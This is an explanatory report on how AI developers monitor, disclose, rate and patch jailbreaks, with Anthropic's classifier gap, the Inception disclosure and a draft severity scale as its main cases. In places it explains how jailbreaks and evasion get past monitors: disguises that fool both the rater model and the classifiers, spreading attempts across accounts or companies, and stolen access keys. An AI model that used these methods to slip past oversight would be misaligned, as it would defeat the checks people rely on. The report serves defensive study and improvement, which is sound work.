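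Clio can also reveal gaps in other monitors. Tamkin and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate how concerning each conversation was, then compared each group's average rating with the share of its conversations that safety classifiers had flagged. The two measures broadly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71. But the classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit text and flagged only 31% of conversations in a group about unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes. They also wrongly flagged CVs, security-related programming questions, and combat statistics for Dungeons & Dragons creatures. Claude may have refused some of the requests that the classifiers missed, so a missed conversation was not necessarily a successful jailbreak.

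Claude also produced the ratings, which the researchers treated as the truth. If a disguise fools both Claude and the classifiers, the two measures agree and the group looks harmless. Staff might still notice its odd form, but they would have no reason to look based on the comparison.

Clio works best on jailbreaks that have already spread. A random sample of one million conversations from the earlier example would contain only about ten of the 1,000 jailbreaks, and those ten might use several techniques. If one technique spread to 100,000 conversations, the sample would contain about 1,000 of them, enough to form a visible group. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse and can't prove a behaviour is absent.

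### What monitors miss

A monitor's average catch rate can be misleading, because the jailbreaks that matter most are the ones that get past the guardrails. Suppose users make 10,000 attempts and the guardrails block 9,000. A monitor that resembles the guardrails flags all the blocked attempts but only half of the 1,000 that succeed. It catches 95% of all attempts but misses 500 working jailbreaks. The 95% in the base-rate example therefore has to be the catch rate for successful jailbreaks, which is much harder to measure.

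An offline monitor can avoid the weaknesses of a live filter. It can take longer over each conversation than the main model did, so Ball and colleagues' theorem about prompt filters, which relies on the filter having less computing power than the model, doesn't apply to it. It can also read the whole conversation and see how it ended. But if the developer builds it from the same model and training examples as the filter, extra time may not help it recognise a disguise that neither has learned.

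Attackers can hide from account monitoring by opening more accounts. If the attacker with 30 conversations spreads them evenly over ten accounts, the chance that any account shows three warning signs falls from 59% to 1%. To see the pattern, the developer has to link the accounts, for example by noticing that they all use the same prompt structure. This is much harder if the attacker writes each request differently, and no single company can do it if the attacker divides the work among several companies' models.

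Privacy rules limit what a developer can collect, because people tell chatbots about their health, employers and families, and the stored conversations could leak or be misused. For general research, Clio drops groups that come from too few accounts and has a model remove any summary that contains private information. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) examines how someone could still extract private information from the output of such a system. For safety investigations, Anthropic turns off some of these protections and lets a small number of staff trace results back to accounts, but it still excludes trusted organisations with zero-retention agreements.

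A privacy-preserving signal also gives the developer less information for patching a jailbreak. Peng and colleagues needed at least one example of a new jailbreak to generate imitations and retrain their classifier, but a signal that an account is probably misusing the model does not include the jailbreak's wording. The developer might learn that a new jailbreak exists and still have to persuade the customer to share it before patching the model.

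Anyone can download the parameters of an *open-weight* model and run it on their own computer, where the developer can't monitor what they ask it. A company that hosts the model for others could monitor its own service, but an attacker can avoid that service. The developer has to learn about new jailbreaks from its own tests and from what people publish, and it can't make users install a patched version.

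### Checking that the guardrails are on

Any of these systems can also fail because nobody has switched it on. On August 14, 2026, Anthropic disclosed in its second Risk Report that between May 2025 and April 2026 its classifiers for biological weapons had not run on any traffic from its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms and produced around 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

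The cause was a setting intended only for internal use. It stopped the classifiers from blocking anything and the system from recording what they would have flagged. Reviewers therefore had no flags to examine and could not tell from the usual records whether there was no misuse or the monitor was not working.

No one needed a jailbreak to get past these classifiers, because they were not running. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and many of those vendors had no screening that could stop even the less sophisticated attackers Anthropic worries about. Anthropic acknowledged that someone planning an attack could probably have got a job with one of the vendors during this period.

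After finding the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message sent on the platforms while the classifiers were off. It rated 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and about 378 came from exercises in which contractors were supposed to attack the model. Staff read the other 62, plus 30 randomly chosen transcripts from the exercises. They found a few conversations with possible harmful uses but no clearly concerning misuse.

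The review makes widespread misuse unlikely but does not rule it out. By the rule of three, finding nothing in 30 transcripts is consistent with a problem in up to about a tenth of the transcripts from the exercises, or around 35 of them. A contractor with bad intentions could also have hidden misuse in those transcripts, because asking for dangerous information was part of the job. And the review relied on Sonnet 5 to recognise harmful requests, so it could have missed requests disguised in a way that Sonnet 5 could not decipher.

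Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short and it believes serious help with a biological weapon would take sustained work. Mowshowitz disagrees with the general argument because an attacker may lack only one or two pieces of knowledge, in which case a single exchange could be enough.

The company was more worried about what the gap implied for the rest of its system, writing that the discovery pointed to "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". Anthropic had not considered the feedback platforms at all in its previous Risk Report, published in February while the classifiers were still off. It has now raised that report's rating of the risk posed by non-novel chemical and biological weapons from very low to low.

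Counting flags separately for each platform could have revealed the problem much earlier. If classifiers had flagged these exchanges at the 0.05% rate that Anthropic later measured on ordinary traffic, there would have been about 66,500 flags in eleven months. Even a rate 1,000 times lower would have produced about 66. Zero flags on a platform where people were deliberately attacking the model was therefore strong evidence that something was broken. Developers can also test every route to the model by sending a harmless request that the classifiers should always flag, and raise an alarm if no flag arrives.

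Such a test has to cover the monitors as well as the blocking classifiers. According to rud.is, a researcher from METR, which evaluates AI systems, spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses. Anthropic has patched some of them. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes wider offline monitoring of its staff's AI agents, and new controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections.

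The same Risk Report describes a second failure on the feedback platforms. A few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain an access key, which for about two weeks gave access to Claude Mythos Preview without blocking classifiers for biology. Anthropic learned of the problem in April 2026 from an outside tip, not from its own monitors, and contained it within 90 minutes.

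## Outside reports, severity ratings and repair

If a developer's monitors miss a jailbreak, someone outside the company may still report it. Staff then have to reproduce it, judge how dangerous it is, choose a response and check that the response worked. A mistake at any of these steps can leave the jailbreak working after the company has marked it as fixed.

### Paying for reports

A bug bounty gives people who find jailbreaks a reason to report them instead of selling or posting them. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes an ongoing programme that pays $1,500 to $26,000 for universal jailbreaks that get past its live classifiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The programme pays more for jailbreaks that unlock more of the subject and get better answers.

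In Anthropic's public demonstration, the four people who got through all eight questions spent an average of 50 hours each. Anthropic calculated that its top payment comes to $520 an hour for that much work. A fixed payment becomes less attractive as guardrails improve, because the same amount for 500 hours of work would be only $52 an hour, and most people who try will find nothing. Anthropic therefore planned to monitor black-market prices for universal jailbreaks, and said it might raise its payments if they were too low.

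A bounty can also help a developer test its monitors, because the developer knows which bounty attempts succeeded but can't count the jailbreaks its monitors missed in ordinary traffic. Anthropic planned to run its offline monitors on bounty traffic to see how many successful attempts they caught. If they flagged 18 out of 20, that would suggest a catch rate of 90%, although monitors with a true rate of 75% would do at least as well about one time in 11. The result may also be too optimistic, since bounty participants intend to report what they find and have little reason to hide it.

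The 2025 programme covered only those weapons, but the HackerOne programme that Anthropic opened for Fable 5 in July 2026 accepts cybersecurity jailbreaks. Anthropic reviews the jailbreaks researchers submit, but its announcement gives no deadline for a reply. Anthropic also says there that getting Claude to reveal its system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model, is not a cybersecurity risk. According to SecurityWeek, when Pliny the Liberator claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5, they posted material that included what they said was its system prompt.

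Other organisations run bounties that cover many companies' models. Mozilla founded one of them, 0DIN, in 2024. One of its public records describes a low-severity jailbreak disclosed on August 19, 2025, and lists three Claude models it worked on. Anyone with access to a catalogue like this can retry old jailbreaks on each new model. 0DIN's *One jailbreak made headlines. We already had 11* reports 130, 91 and 11 working techniques against successive Anthropic releases. The last count was for Fable 5 on its first day. The drop fits other evidence that guardrails have improved, but people had had very little time to attack Fable 5. 0DIN also sells a scanner based on the jailbreaks it collects, so it benefits when old ones still work.

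### Watching forums and markets

Some people will never report a jailbreak, whatever the bounty. Anthropic pays outside companies to search public forums and black markets for universal jailbreaks and stolen access keys. They look especially for keys from organisations Anthropic has exempted from its classifiers, because a thief with one of those keys has fewer guardrails to get past.

Mascellino (2026), in *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform*, reported that a Russian-speaking hacker known as Trim had built a commercial hacking tool on jailbroken Claude models. Customers of such a tool don't need to know how to jailbreak a model. The seller has a financial reason to find a new variant of the jailbreak each time a patch breaks the product.

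Anthropic thought in 2025 that a secret jailbreak was unlikely to give an attacker lasting help with a weapon. The attacker would have to find or buy it well before bounty participants or people who post jailbreaks publicly discovered it, and every other buyer would have to keep quiet. This argument is reasonable for a jailbreak that many people are looking for, but Shen and colleagues found in 2023 that people sometimes keep jailbreaks secret for months.

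### Coordinated disclosure and the Inception complaint

In coordinated disclosure, a researcher reports a flaw privately and gives the developer time to fix it before publishing. When a flaw affects several companies, a neutral organisation may contact them all. The CERT Coordination Center, part of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, did this in 2025 for Inception, a jailbreak that researcher David Kuszmar had reported. Inception relies on fictional scenarios, and almost the same wording worked on eight products, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

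The CERT Coordination Center notified Anthropic and four other companies on March 6, Meta on March 18 and X on April 8, according to its note *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025). It published the note on April 25, giving the companies between 17 and 50 days to respond. It wrote that various companies had changed their services to prevent the jailbreak, but the note includes a statement from only one company, DeepSeek, and lists the status of the other six, including Anthropic, as unknown. The note leaves out which versions of Claude were safe, which is basic information in a notice about a software flaw.

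Kuszmar wrote about the subject again in July 2026 in the magazine *IEEE Spectrum*. A summary by AInauten News says that the exploits worked on nearly all major language models and that Kuszmar wanted companies to slow deployment and be more open. The Greek technology site iGuRu reports that Kuszmar and colleagues from CERT had found seven jailbreaks, two of which worked on Claude. Anthropic marked those two as "resolved". A few days before Anthropic's stock market listing, Kuszmar tried Inception again and found exactly the same prompts still worked.

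iGuRu published this complaint on December 5, 2026, more than 19 months after CERT's public note. Kuszmar says that Anthropic did not answer the reports. If Kuszmar's account is right, this is a more basic failure than most of the jailbreak revivals described so far, because nobody needed a variant.

A jailbreak marked as resolved could still work for several reasons. Anthropic might have patched one model and lost the repair in a later one, or "resolved" might have meant only that staff had closed the report. The prompt might also work only some of the time, and Anthropic might have concluded that it was fixed after a few failed attempts. To tell these explanations apart, someone would need the model version, date and number of attempts for each test. CERT called the two jailbreaks in its note low in severity on their own, which might explain a slow repair but not a mistaken claim that the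 repair was finished.

Kuszmar also links the jailbreak to incidents in which Claude agents got into other organisations' systems, but the evidence for this is weak. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases, all during cybersecurity tests that one outside partner had built. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. They were running without the usual cybersecurity guardrails, as is standard in such tests, so no one needed a jailbreak to get past them.

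There was a similar complaint about older models. Begeek's *Claude : des garde-fous sexuels faciles à contourner* (2026) reported in August that users could easily get explicit sexual content from Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 3 and Haiku 4.5, and that the researcher who told Anthropic seemed to have received no real answer. Software developers could still use all three models through Anthropic, and two of them also through Microsoft's and Amazon's cloud services. A patch to the newest model does not fix the problem for people using these older ones.

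Disclosure can also work well. Willison describes a paper in which researchers found a way to recover the hidden reasoning of several companies' models. All the companies acknowledged the report, and the researchers could no longer carry out the attacks. The case also shows how an old model can make a newer one less secure. Models in the same family shared an encryption key, so an attacker could take encrypted reasoning from a strong model and get the weakest one to reveal it. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the easiest to attack, and it still had a feature that Anthropic had removed from its 4.6 models.

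### Rating a jailbreak

A company that receives many reports has to decide which to deal with first. Anthropic's draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale has five levels, from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). Staff score each jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | Question | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take attackers beyond their existing tools? | No further | It produces expert-level work, or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences |
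| Breadth | How many targets or kinds of attack does it work on? | One vulnerability | Many |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort turns the known technique into an attack? | A lot, from someone skilled with language models | Very little, because the model does most of the work |
| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker get the technique? | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public |

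Capability gain and ease of weaponisation involve different skills. One jailbreak might help an expert hacker a great deal but work only for someone very good at prompting. Another might be simple to use but produce so many false leads that only an expert could pick out the real ones. Anthropic would give the second a lower score for capability gain, because the attacker still has to supply the expert judgment.

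Staff add the four scores to get a provisional level, which they can raise but not lower. Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below it. Adding scores makes sense on such a scale if each extra point on an axis multiplies the risk, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms.

Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used logging component. Anthropic assumes that in December 2021 only the jailbroken model could find it, so the capability gain is high. The technique scores zero for breadth if it finds only this flaw, and zero for discoverability if a trusted researcher keeps the technique secret. The total might then be modest. But under the draft, staff can raise the level if one result is severe enough to need a response by itself, such as a new, hard-to-find critical flaw in widely used software.

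Today the same jailbreak adds nothing to existing scanners, so it gets level 0 even if it is public and anybody can use it.

### Objections to the scale

Anthropic has good reason to measure a jailbreak's severity against existing tools, because a patch can prevent only the harm that the jailbreak adds. Blocking something that free scanners already do would inconvenience programmers without stopping attackers.

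But the baseline also includes other companies' public models. Suppose three companies release models with the same new hacking ability in the same month, and one jailbreak unlocks it in all three. Each company can point to the other two and conclude that the jailbreak of its own model adds nothing. Attackers have still gained an ability they lacked a month earlier, and they would lose it if all three companies patched their models. The companies could avoid this by comparing the jailbreak with the tools available before the three releases, or by rating it once for all affected models.

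A rating can also become too low over time. A jailbreak that adds nothing beyond what other tools offer on today's model might be serious on next year's, if it still works and the new model can find flaws that no other tool can. A rating therefore needs a date and a model version, and staff have to redo it when the model or the available tools change.

The developer has a financial interest in a low rating, especially if a high one could take its model off the market. The rule against lowering the final level offers limited protection, because scoring the capability gain at zero ends the process before that rule applies. Anthropic and the US government disagreed about the capability gain in the Fable 5 case. People who report jailbreaks may want a high rating, since it can bring them more money and attention. An outside rater could check both sides if the developer disclosed which tasks and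 rival tools it used for comparison and how often each succeeded.

The discoverability axis gives researchers an incentive to publish jailbreaks. A jailbreak scores lower while it is kept secret, so a researcher who gets no reply can raise its score by publishing it. A developer could remove this incentive by rating every report as if the technique would become public on a set date.

The draft also lets staff raise the severity level when they have no quick repair because the jailbreak uses a fundamental ability. This might have applied to the Fable 5 jailbreak if Moussouris, quoted in Willison (2026), was right that any repair would weaken the model for defenders. But Anthropic's tests of other models suggested that the capability gain was zero. If so, the scoring would have stopped before anyone considered how hard the repair was.

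The scale covers only cybersecurity, so a company that used it to rank jailbreak reports would need another scale for jailbreaks that produce other content, such as drug recipes or sexual material.

### Choosing a response

Anthropic says it chooses a response based on whether the jailbreak is public, how well and how universally it works, what each repair would require, and how much that repair would disrupt honest users. Some responses are much faster than others.

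| Response | Speed | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ban the account | Immediate, once staff confirm misuse | Other people can still use the jailbreak, and the attacker can open a new account |
| Block the reported wording | Very fast | Small changes may get through |
| Make a classifier stricter | Fast, with no retraining | It blocks more harmless requests |
| Retrain a classifier | Often 1 to 10 days | Unfamiliar variants may get through, and over-refusal may rise |
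| Retrain the main model | Slower | Expensive, and the developer has to repeat it for each model |
| Design a new kind of guardrail | Weeks to months | The jailbreak may keep working in the meantime |
| Withdraw the model | Hours | Every user loses it |

A developer can combine these measures. It might ban the account and make the classifier stricter on the first day, then loosen it once a retrained version is ready. Kuszmar argues that even a simple blacklist would have caught the unchanged Inception prompts.

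Retraining a classifier takes much less time than releasing it. In a trial that Anthropic described in 2025, creating a new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took another one to two hours, but putting it into the live service could take days. A developer may speed up repairs more by shortening its release process than by training faster. It still has to leave enough time for testing, since a rushed patch can block thousands of honest users.

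Speed matters because it determines how much of the time a working jailbreak is available. If each public jailbreak works for R days before its repair, and the next one appears G days after that repair, then

share of time with a working public jailbreak = R/(R + G)

In 2025 Anthropic expected highly effective universal jailbreaks for weapons to be publicly available on no more than 10% to 20% of days. If each repair takes three days, staying within 10% requires at least 27 days between a repair and the next jailbreak. If each repair takes ten days, the gap must be at least 90 days.

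Halving R reduces this share by exactly as much as doubling G. Faster repairs can therefore make up for guardrails that are easier to break, but only to a point. If each repair takes three days and a new variant appears one day later, attackers have a working jailbreak 75% of the time. The formula leaves out secret jailbreaks, which may work for months because nobody has told the developer about them.

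### Testing a repair

The developer should run the reported prompt many times before and after the patch. If the patched system refuses it 300 times in a row, the rule of three puts the prompt's remaining success rate below about 1%. Passing this test shows only that the developer has dealt with the wording in the report.

The next test uses variants that the people making the patch have not seen, including new wordings, new requests and new disguises.

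Anthropic tried a realistic version of this test on about 16,000 prompts from human red-teaming. It split them by date and used the Rapid Response method to retrain a classifier on the earlier half. Attack success on the later half fell from 11% to 0.53%. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have needed 131 tries for an even chance of success, instead of six. Splitting the prompts by date is better than splitting them at random, because a real patch has to work on prompts that people write later. But the testers who wrote the later half had never faced the retrained classifier, so they couldn't adapt to it.

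The same retraining made the classifier block more harmless prompts on sets such as GPQA-bio, a collection of difficult biology questions. The share blocked rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. An average over all users might hide this increase, because few people ask advanced biology questions. The developer therefore needs harmless look-alikes from the people a patch is most likely to affect. Anthropic thought training on more harmless questions of this kind would probably reduce the problem.

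The developer should also rerun every jailbreak it knows about, including those that other companies' users found. Anthropic reran successful attacks from its bug bounty. An older version of its classifiers blocked 93.1% of them, and the version it was preparing to release blocked 98.3%, so a few still worked on the newer version.

Jailbreaks can keep working for months. Futurism describes a Ben-Gurion University study in which a technique more than seven months old still worked on many leading chatbots. *From safety research prompt to cross-model universal*, a more recent test of 23 models from seven companies, also found frontier models vulnerable to older jailbreaks. A new jailbreak, tested in the same study on 179 harmful prompts, succeeded 84 to 100% of the time on the nine weakest models but never fully succeeded on Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 or several recent Claude models. A company that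 learns of a jailbreak in a competitor's product should therefore test its own product, but the result may differ.

These tests need to cover every model and service that customers can still use, including old versions and those hosted on other companies' clouds. Finally, the developer can ask the person who reported the jailbreak, and some people who have never seen it, to attack the patched system for a few days. These testers can learn from each refusal and change their prompts, which isn't possible with a fixed set.

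### Measures a company could publish

Companies often announce only that they have fixed a jailbreak. Outsiders would learn much more from five measures. For example, the bookshop's owner might publish these figures after repairing the diary trick.

| Measure | Bookshop's result |
|---|---|
| Time to detection | 8 days, from the first known use on March 1 to March 9 |
| Time to repair | 3 days, from March 9 to March 12 |
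| Unseen variants blocked | 180 of 200, up from 60 before the repair |
| Harmless look-alikes refused | 9 of 100, up from 2 |
| Recurrence | 1 of 20 repaired tricks worked again within three months |

The patch raised the share of variants blocked from 30% to 90%, but a customer who tried seven independent variants would still have a slightly better than even chance of learning who the murderer was. The patch also made the chatbot refuse seven more of every 100 harmless requests that resembled the trick.

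The published time to detection depends on how far back the company's records go. If the company deletes conversations after 30 days, it may have no record of a jailbreak's first use, and the true time could be much longer. With zero data retention, it may have to rely on outside reports and public posts.

A company should measure time to repair from when a report arrives, even if staff don't read it for a month, to when the patch works on every affected model. It should also publish its slowest repairs and the number of reports still open. Otherwise it could claim an average of three days by leaving out the jailbreaks it never fixed.

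The share of variants blocked means little unless outsiders know who wrote the variants and how different they were from the original. A company could score 100% by testing variants that change only the punctuation. An independent tester could write the variants instead, keep them secret until the patch was ready and use the same method for several companies. The tester could do the same with the harmless look-alikes, which would show whether a company had improved one score at the expense of the other.

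To measure recurrence, the company has to keep retesting jailbreaks after it closes the reports, on a schedule and whenever it changes a model or classifier. If the original wording works again, the company should reopen the old report and count the repair time from the original date. By that rule, if Kuszmar's account is correct and Anthropic never fully fixed Inception, the repair had already taken about 21 months by December 2026, counting from when CERT first notified Anthropic.
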